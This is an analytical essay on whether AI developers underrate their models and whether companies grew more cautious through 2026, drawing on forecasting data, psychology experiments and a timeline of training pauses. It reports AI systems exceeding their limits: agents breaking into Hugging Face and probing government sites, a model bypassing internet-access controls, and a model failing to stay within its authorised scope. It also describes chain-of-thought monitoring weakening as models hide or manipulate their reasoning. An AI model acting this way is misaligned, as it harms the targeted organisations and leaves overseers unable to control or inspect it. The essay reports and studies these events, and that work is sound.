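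Developers may have failed to see how powerful their systems had become, or they may have been cautious about what to tell the public. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's reading that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, and a company near such a threshold has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible numbers. Part of the difference also came from the data, because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that the exact speed-up was hard to determine.

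In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they might rate a similar model's work too highly. The trend is steep enough to matter even if the percentages are off. Lifland and colleagues extended it to project that by late 2027, AI systems will be such good researchers that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI ones.

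OpenAI made a rare public forecast that can be compared with a later announcement. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the research. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, noted that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. "Intern" is a generous description of a system that needs help that often, even though human interns need help too.

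OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal almost exactly on time, which suggests its leaders' expectations were about right or a little high. If they had seriously underrated AI, the company should have reached the goal well before its deadline. This evidence is weak because OpenAI chose the goal, defined success and measured it. It could also have had a system that met the definition months earlier and waited to announce it.

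### Whether the two errors fit together

The record is mixed, and the forecasts below only partly fit the rule that people expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it in practice.

| Subject | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Professional forecasters | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Mathematics olympiad gold by July 2025 | Experts; superforecasters | 8.6%; 2.3% chance | It happened | Too low |
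| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Mostly junior AI professionals | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | AI experts | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Published AI researchers | About 2054 | OpenAI claimed it in 2026 | Too late, if the proof holds |
| Share of code that AI writes | Amodei | 90% by September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too early |
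| Time AI saves on a programming task, 2025 | Experienced programmers | 24% saved | 19% lost | Too high |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Mostly junior AI professionals | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem, 2025 | Mostly junior AI professionals | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

Revenue is the clearest exception. The forecasters in Epoch AI's study expected fast progress but still predicted only about half of what the three companies were earning by the end of 2025. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because customers can overpay for a tool that disappoints them, just as the programmers in METR's trial overrated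 one that slowed them down. But forecasters who consistently exaggerated AI's practical effects would have predicted too much revenue. The forecasters also correctly expected little change in employment or economic growth by 2026.

The direction of people's errors seems to depend more on whether they had a record to check than on whether they were estimating something practical. Test scores and revenue follow trends that anyone can look up, and forecasters went wrong by expecting fast growth to slow. Most people have no such record of the time they save at work, so they judge by how the work felt. Programming with AI may feel easier even when it takes longer, because the programmer spends some of that time reading or waiting instead of solving the problem.

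The forecasting record also gives reason for caution about Sutskever's prediction about the public. The 421 forecasters expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem to rise from under half a percent to 2% in 2025. The share reached about 0.6%, even though AI improved roughly as fast as they had expected. Some who gave higher figures had expected fears about jobs and AI safety to attract far more attention.

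If seeing AI's errors made people underrate it, the people who dealt with those errors most should have underrated it most. The evidence suggests the reverse. The programmers in METR's study spent hours correcting AI's mistakes and overestimated how much it helped them, while many of the superforecasters, who had much less reason to use AI for difficult work, expected the least of it. However, the two groups were answering different questions, and people who like AI are more likely to use it all day. Only an experiment that shows some people more errors than others can separate the effect of seeing errors from existing differences between the people who see them.

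## How seeing errors changes estimates of ability

Psychologists and economists have run experiments of this kind, mostly on members of the public. They generally find that people trust a machine less after seeing it fail, as Sutskever's explanation requires. But people often expect too much of the machine at first, so losing some trust can make their estimates more accurate.

### Algorithm aversion

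Algorithm aversion is the tendency to lose trust in a machine after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in five studies with 2,367 participants (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015).

In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. Their task was to predict how successful past students had been compared with their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, one made 15 predictions and saw how they turned out, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more predictions would depend on the model's answers or their own.

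People's errors on this task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. Yet participants who had seen both forecast were less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it forecast. The published test statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between having seen the model and rejecting it. When 354 new participants chose between the model and another person, the correlation was 0.23. It was only 0.12 and 0.15 in two online studies with 410 and 1,036 participants. People in those studies ranked US states by their number of air passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the remaining study, 206 people saw both forecasters perform, and the aversion to the model appeared under three different payment rules.

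Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Among these people alone, aversion to the model was still clear in three of the four studies with a comparison group, but in the other, a study of 410 people, it could have been due to chance.

People who had seen the model err did not think too little of it, however. They still believed it was much more accurate than it was:

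| Prediction | Expected by people who had seen neither forecaster | Expected by people who had seen this one | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model within five percentiles of a student's result | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Participant within five percentiles | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Model exactly right about a state's rank, out of 50 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Participant exactly right, out of 50 | 17 | 8 | 2 |

The actual percentages are calculated from the average winnings each choice would have brought. Experience moved people's estimates for both forecasters closer to the truth, and in the airline task it halved both estimates. Their confidence fell less evenly. In the first study, people who had seen neither forecaster rated their confidence in the model 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen the model predict rated it 2.49, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Confidence in their own predictions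 differed much less, 2.70 against 2.47, which could have been chance. Across the studies, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human bet on the human. A developer could likewise have a fair idea of what a model can do and still be reluctant to treat it as powerful. Sutskever describes this gap between belief and feeling.

### Algorithm appreciation

People who have not seen a machine err often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

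weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would typically have added nine pounds after advice from an algorithm and six after advice from other people. The preference for the algorithm also appeared when 215 people predicted the popularity of songs and 286 predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers who study such decisions had expected the opposite.

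The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies too chose the model more often than themselves when they had not seen either one forecast. People seem to start with high expectations of machines and lower them after seeing errors.

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than a group of 301 lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. An engineer who reviews AI-written code is also skilled at the task and used to trusting her own judgment, so she might discount a machine's good work too. But the professionals had not built the algorithm and had no special knowledge of how it worked.

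### What people infer from a single answer

Nobody can try an AI model on every task, so people judge it by generalising from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to generalise the human generalisation function. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

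For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. The researchers then trained a program on the judgments to predict when people would. For new pairs, it predicted an average probability of change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People thus seem to give errors more weight than successes, although these figures measure how often people change their estimates, not by how much.

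In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), the Harvard economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux argue that people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, which they call human projection. They propose this as a reason why some errors affect estimates of ability more than others. Failing an easy question is good evidence that a person knows little, and people draw the same conclusion about a machine that fails one.

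Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students fail 2% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and weak students fail 20% and 80%. If the student fails a hard question, the probability that she is strong falls from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.80), or 33%. If she fails an easy one, it falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.20), or 9%. Suppose also that a strong AI system fails 20% of questions and a weak one fails 40%, however hard people find the questions. Any failure should then lower the probability that the system is strong from 50% to 33%. Someone who judges the system like a student will lower it to 9% after an easy failure, and so underrate the system.

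Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 questions from school mathematics exams. The 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and did about as well on questions that people found hard as on easy ones. The 911 participants who predicted its results expected 80% on average, close to its actual score. But they expected around 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, so they overrated it on the easiest questions and underrated it on the hardest.

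The participants then saw ChatGPT answer one question and revised their estimate for another, hard one. Among the 425 people who saw it fail, the drop in the estimate was 0.076 percentage points smaller for each additional percent of humans who got the failed question wrong. The estimate therefore fell about five points more when ChatGPT failed a question that 9% of people get wrong than when it failed one that 77% get wrong. This difference is much smaller than in the invented example.

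Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed. Among 386 people who saw a correct answer, the coefficient on difficulty was 0.164, so estimates were about 13 points higher after success on a question that 87% of people fail than after success on one that 7% fail. If people judge today's models the same way, the extra credit for proving a hard theorem may outweigh the extra penalty for miscounting the letters in a word. Part of the difference may have arisen because people were predicting performance on a hard question, so success on another hard one seemed more relevant.

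A field experiment with real users found a clearer penalty for strange errors. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current and expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Half saw errors that a person might make, and the others saw errors that made little sense. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install one would be a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers equally useless, but the stranger errors reduced trust by 75% more. Of the parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, and only 1.3% (about 6 people) went on to use it. Among the others, 49% chose the link to Dewey and 3.3% (about 15 people) used it.

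### How much fewer errors help

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond as an AI tool fails less often. They had 577 American adults watch the tool draw ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for a reward of 50 cents per success.

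The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about a third of a standard deviation. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times the probability of success, so these bids imply a 54% chance of success after one error and 42% after five. The tool's actual success rates were 90% and 50%.

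Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill at doing so. That could explain the low bids after one error, but the same doubt should also have lowered the bids after five errors to about 15 cents. More probably, ten examples were too few to overcome people's existing opinions of AI. Sutskever's prediction holds only if estimates rise a good deal once errors become rare, but in this experiment they rose only a little.

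Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones, as human projection implies. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could have been chance. This does not refute Dreyfuss and Raux, because a five-percentage-point difference in expected success is worth only 2.5 cents, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five cents. An unplanned analysis suggested that errors on simple diagrams may have put off participants who rarely followed news and other content about AI. Developers are very unlike that group, so the strange mistakes of AI models may bother them less than they bother the public.

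### When people overrate AI

The same habits of inference can make people trust AI too much. Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models by how well people's predicted expectations matched what each model could do. GPT-4 scored highest when the researchers gave right and wrong answers equal weight. When they gave wrong answers much more weight, to represent someone who would use a model only if 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last, slightly behind much weaker models. It answered enough questions correctly that people would trust it on others it got wrong. In one case, a different model solved an economics problem, which raised people's expectations, and then failed at basic arithmetic.

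More experience does not necessarily correct this mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 mathematics questions to either an AI system or a human, and told them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard questions. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box". The researchers had chosen the success rates to encourage overuse, so the experiment shows that the mistake can persist through dozens of trials, but not how common it is.

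In their theoretical model of human projection as AI improves, people adopt AI later than they should because its failures on easy tasks put them off, and then use it even for tasks that humans do better. Developers who reasoned this way would underrate AI for a time and then overrate it. That would produce the abrupt change of attitude that Sutskever expects, but some of the resulting alarm would be excessive.

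Errors often leave little impression on ordinary users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey, found that most users could recall a good experience with generative AI but not a bad one. Proficient users had a higher opinion of it than casual users did, perhaps because people who like a tool use it more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust over hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Some went back to ordinary web searches, while others became more careful but used ChatGPT as much as before.

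Skilled professionals misjudge AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In another study they cite, accurate AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about AGI, argues, but does not show experimentally, that AI experts also tend to see human qualities in machines, partly because the experts are under pressure to seem competent.

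### Whether developers would react the same way

None of these experiments recruited the people who build frontier models. METR's trial of programmers and Anthropic's staff surveys come closer, but neither varied how many errors people saw.

The most obvious difference between developers and the participants is how many examples they see. A few dozen can mislead anyone. An engineer who has read thousands of a model's answers should know roughly how often it fails and at what, but METR's trial suggests that experience helps only if people learn what the right answer was.

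Developers also see models improve. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right, since the statistical model was fixed, and so had a reason to forgive a person's error but not the model's. A developer expects the next version to fix many of the current one's errors, so the same failure should lower the developer's estimate of AI ability less.

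Developers can also fix some errors themselves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This makes developers less likely to dismiss their systems because of errors. But people who feel able to correct a system may also feel less need to fear it, which would count against Sutskever's prediction.

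The experiments differ most from his prediction in what they measured, which was whether people would use a system, pay for it or expect it to be right, not whether they feared it. A bizarre mistake may make someone stop using a chatbot and also fear it more. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) adds that people expect GPT-4o's choices to be closer to a human's than they are. A person could therefore estimate a model's ability correctly and still be wrong about how it will behave.

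An AI company could test the prediction on its own engineers before they had used its next model. It would tell them all the model's overall success rate and show them the same impressive successes, but a randomly chosen half would see many failures on easy tasks and the other half would see few. Since everyone would know the success rate, a lower forecast from those who saw more failures would be a mistake. Half of each group would also see how earlier models had done on the same tasks, to test whether knowing the trend removes the effect. The company would need about 350 engineers, roughly 20 times as many as Anthropic surveyed about each model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

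The engineers would forecast how well the model and its successor would do on new tasks, and the company would later check the forecasts. To measure alarm by what the engineers do as well as what they say, the company could also let them divide a real budget of computing time between improving the model and testing it for dangers. If Sutskever is right, engineers who saw many failures would underestimate the models and give less time to the tests. If they underestimated the models but gave the tests just as much time, that would mean seeing mistakes led them to underrate AI's power but did not delay their alarm.

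## Whether AI companies grew more alarmed and more cautious

No AI company has published such an experiment, so the best evidence of alarm is what companies and their employees did as their models improved. In the year after Sutskever's prediction, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training and withheld models from the public, and their leaders asked the whole industry to slow down. Both companies also kept releasing stronger models. As far as outsiders know, they slowed training only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

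### Caution before the prediction

AI companies have sometimes been more cautious with weaker systems than with stronger ones. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that now look exaggerated. In late 2022 it released the far more capable ChatGPT to the public. If companies reliably became more cautious as their systems grew more powerful, OpenAI should have hesitated more over ChatGPT. A defender of Sutskever could answer that neither system felt powerful to its builders.

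In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Public statements could hardly become more alarming after that, so statements from 2026 are a poor measure of how much alarm had grown. Signing also required very little sacrifice. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

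Amodei opposed a slowdown in 2023 and still thinks he was right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own, carry out cyberattacks, or engage in significant deception. Studying their dangers, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. He partly agrees with Sutskever, because he wanted to slow down only once models were capable. But his argument is about when a delay becomes useful, and someone could accept it without being more afraid than they were in 2023.

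Amodei was openly worried months before he called for a slowdown. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the remedies too weak. He summarized Amodei as warning that AI might kill everyone, but advising against calling for anything too burdensome and essentially reaffirming his commitment to racing.

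A month later Anthropic, the company best known for caution, loosened its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change came three months after Sutskever predicted that companies would become much more paranoid.

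### The record to December 2026

The table lists the main events with the reasons people gave for them. It includes two accidents so that the order is clear.

| Date | Event | Kind | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 for nine months | Costly action | Fake news, impersonation and spam |
| May 2023 | Heads of three leading companies sign the extinction statement | Statement | Risk of extinction |
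| January 2026 | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* | Statement | Dangers of powerful AI |
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Statement, towards less caution | Competition |
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | Costly action | A large increase in capability |
| June | Amodei calls for faster AI policy | Statement | Growing capability |
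| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Accident | – |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks | Costly action | Hacking risk and the need for tighter controls |
| August | Anthropic pauses some training and outside hacking tests | Costly action | Better alignment and security |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra | Continued release | Safeguards against misuse |
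| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist calls for "extreme caution" | Statement | Rapid progress and weakening oversight |
| By 9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Costly action by an employee | AI could kill everyone |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and three rivals agree | Statement | Faster progress and the July break-in |
| Mid-September | Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown | Statement, towards less caution | Companies can manage safety themselves |
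| 20 September | An OpenAI model gets round controls on internet access | Accident | – |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | Continued release | Ordinary product launch |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Costly action | The accident of 20 September |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Costly action | The model exceeded its authority in tests |
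| By late October | Anthropic decides to delay pretraining its next model | Costly action | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Early November | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber; Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Continued release | Ordinary product launches |
| 22 November | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes common limits | Statement | AI may soon transform its own training |
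| 30 November | Anthropic and OpenAI call for binding limits | Statement | Progress may outrun human control |

### What the companies gave up

The April restriction is the clearest case of a company making a sacrifice because its model had become more capable. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had decided against a general release because of a large increase in capability. It instead gave a limited group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

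No law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and no break-in by an AI agent had yet become public. Anthropic began holding the model back in February. Its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April, and it disclosed the breaches in July. The restriction therefore comes close to the evidence that would best support Sutskever, but it does not show that Anthropic slowed its work on the next model. The company also dropped its pledge to pause in February, so it became less willing to stop building models while taking more care over who could use them.

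OpenAI began limiting its own development work in August. Reuters reported that on the 7th, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, and stopped internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On the 18th, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th.

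The September pause was broader. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* attributes it to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, the pause followed a model's misbehaviour. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

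A shelved product is stronger evidence of caution than a paused training run because customers can check it. They know they never received GPT-6.1 Astra, but they have only OpenAI's account of what its researchers stopped doing in September and how much the company lost as a result.

Anthropic's delay raises the same difficulty. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January because it had not reached the standard of alignment and security it had decided to require for its next generation of models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal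 vulnerabilities. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, but acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a rival could increase it by about 27% while Anthropic waited six weeks. But the delay is small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. Suppose the company works twice as fast as it did a year ago and loses six weeks in every 26. It would make 40 weeks of progress at its old pace in the remaining 20 weeks, so it would still advance about one and a half times as fast as before. Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown.

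Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, as techtrenches.dev's writer complains, and outsiders may not see pretraining begin either. The writer found better evidence in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling its shares, in which the company disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the writer accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

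The prospectus also makes the stock market's reaction hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index provider was adding them to its indexes. The rise therefore may not show that investors thought the delay would cost little or even help.

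### What carried on

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out critical hacking ability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In early November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated as critical for cybersecurity, according to a headline listed by Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 while delaying its next model.

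Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays". The company kept updating the models it already sold. A writer at techtrenches.dev concludes that the products selling that quarter came out on time.

Continued releases are fairly weak evidence against Sutskever, because he wants companies to show people AI step by step. A company that releases each model with safeguards and watches what happens may be doing what he recommends. The speed of training matters more, since a company can become much more powerful without releasing anything, and the leading companies were still racing to train better models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves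 itself because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He adds that he does not think researchers as a group should greatly speed up the field. His position resembles that of the frightened company described earlier, which continues because its rivals do.

Anthropic has introduced one rule against this kind of self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Researchers can still use the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make them 20% faster than the old one, a two-week wait delays progress by a little over two days. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

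Anthropic also listed its shares on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. The company now has shareholders who may object to long delays, and its prospectus warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but argues that technology companies pursue profit unless regulation changes their incentives. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Altman, by contrast, ruled out a listing in 2026 because OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision postponed a large sale of shares, although companies delay listings for many reasons.

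ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. But he also revealed that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His conduct was more cautious than his position on policy, which is the reverse of what critics say about Amodei. The delay also shows that a company can take its own model's dangers seriously without believing that the industry needs a coordinated slowdown.

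Musk supported Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Hassabis also endorsed the essay, but Google DeepMind is not known to have paused training. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China seemed to have similar doubts. Sutskever predicted a change at "all AI companies", but so far only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused training.

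### What people inside the companies said

Pachocki traces his own alarm to the summer of 2023, when he and a colleague saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before they answer. They spent the night at the office trying to absorb the "sobering fact" that machines meaningfully smarter than themselves would exist in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert people. This is close to the experience that Sutskever thinks most developers have not had, but at first it led to very little of the conduct Sutskever expects. OpenAI released reasoning models and built stronger ones, and Pachocki published his call for extreme caution three years after that night.

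By then Pachocki was worried about oversight as well as power. OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company avoids training models on what this reasoning looks like, so that they gain nothing by hiding bad intentions. Pachocki writes that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any down. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

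Amodei linked his phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of the same name from employees of frontier AI companies. Signing such a letter carries some risk for an employee, but little once the chief executive supports its aim.

Jacob Coxon gave up more when he left Anthropic. He said at the time that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he lost shares in a company that was about to hold the largest initial public offering on record. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but one resignation is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees, nearly all of whom stayed.

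Mills (2026) gives the widest account of staff opinion in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Some thought the problems of control were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profit first.

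Mills does not name these people, and those who talk to reporters about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. "Many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the pretraining delay and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models.

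If the employees are right about their executives, the people who work most closely with the models are the most alarmed, as Sutskever's theory implies. But some of them want companies to keep their strongest models to themselves, which would weaken the process he hopes for, because the public, governments and most outside researchers would no longer see those models. Fear inside the companies could then keep growing while everyone else judged AI by older and weaker models.

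### Whether rivals worked together

OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked together on safety before Sutskever predicted that rivals would collaborate. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results. That exercise is part of the baseline for judging his prediction.

The most concrete change since then concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. They check whether the company follows its safety rules, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights a sentence in which Amodei conceded the weakness of Anthropic's reports about itself: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

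Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that the company had begun working with them by late November. Altman promised in September that OpenAI would do the same, but there is less public evidence that it has. Even if both companies fully keep their promises, each will have opened itself to outsiders without sharing anything with its rival. Embedded evaluators would still make a later agreement between them more believable, because each company could learn from a third party whether the other had stopped.

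Pachocki proposed something closer to collaboration in an essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Pachocki published years of OpenAI's internal data on this measure. He suggested that all developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not pass until they had reached a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone he has in mind is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist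 Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to use the same test text and correct for the difference. It also mainly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. The reasoning models that kept Pachocki at the office in 2023 drew new abilities out of models that had already finished pretraining, so a company could make a model much more dangerous without passing a limit based on perplexity alone. This is presumably why he asks for other measurements. The proposal leaves open exactly what the milestone would be and who would verify that a company had reached it.

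Altman said he hoped the field could "agree to common limits", in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity'* (2026). Eight days later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards before each threshold. Amodei published five principles for legislation the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic now want similar things, which fits Sutskever's forecast that their strategies would converge, but they have not announced a limit that binds them both. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law gives rivals a reason to be careful about agreeing to hold back their products.

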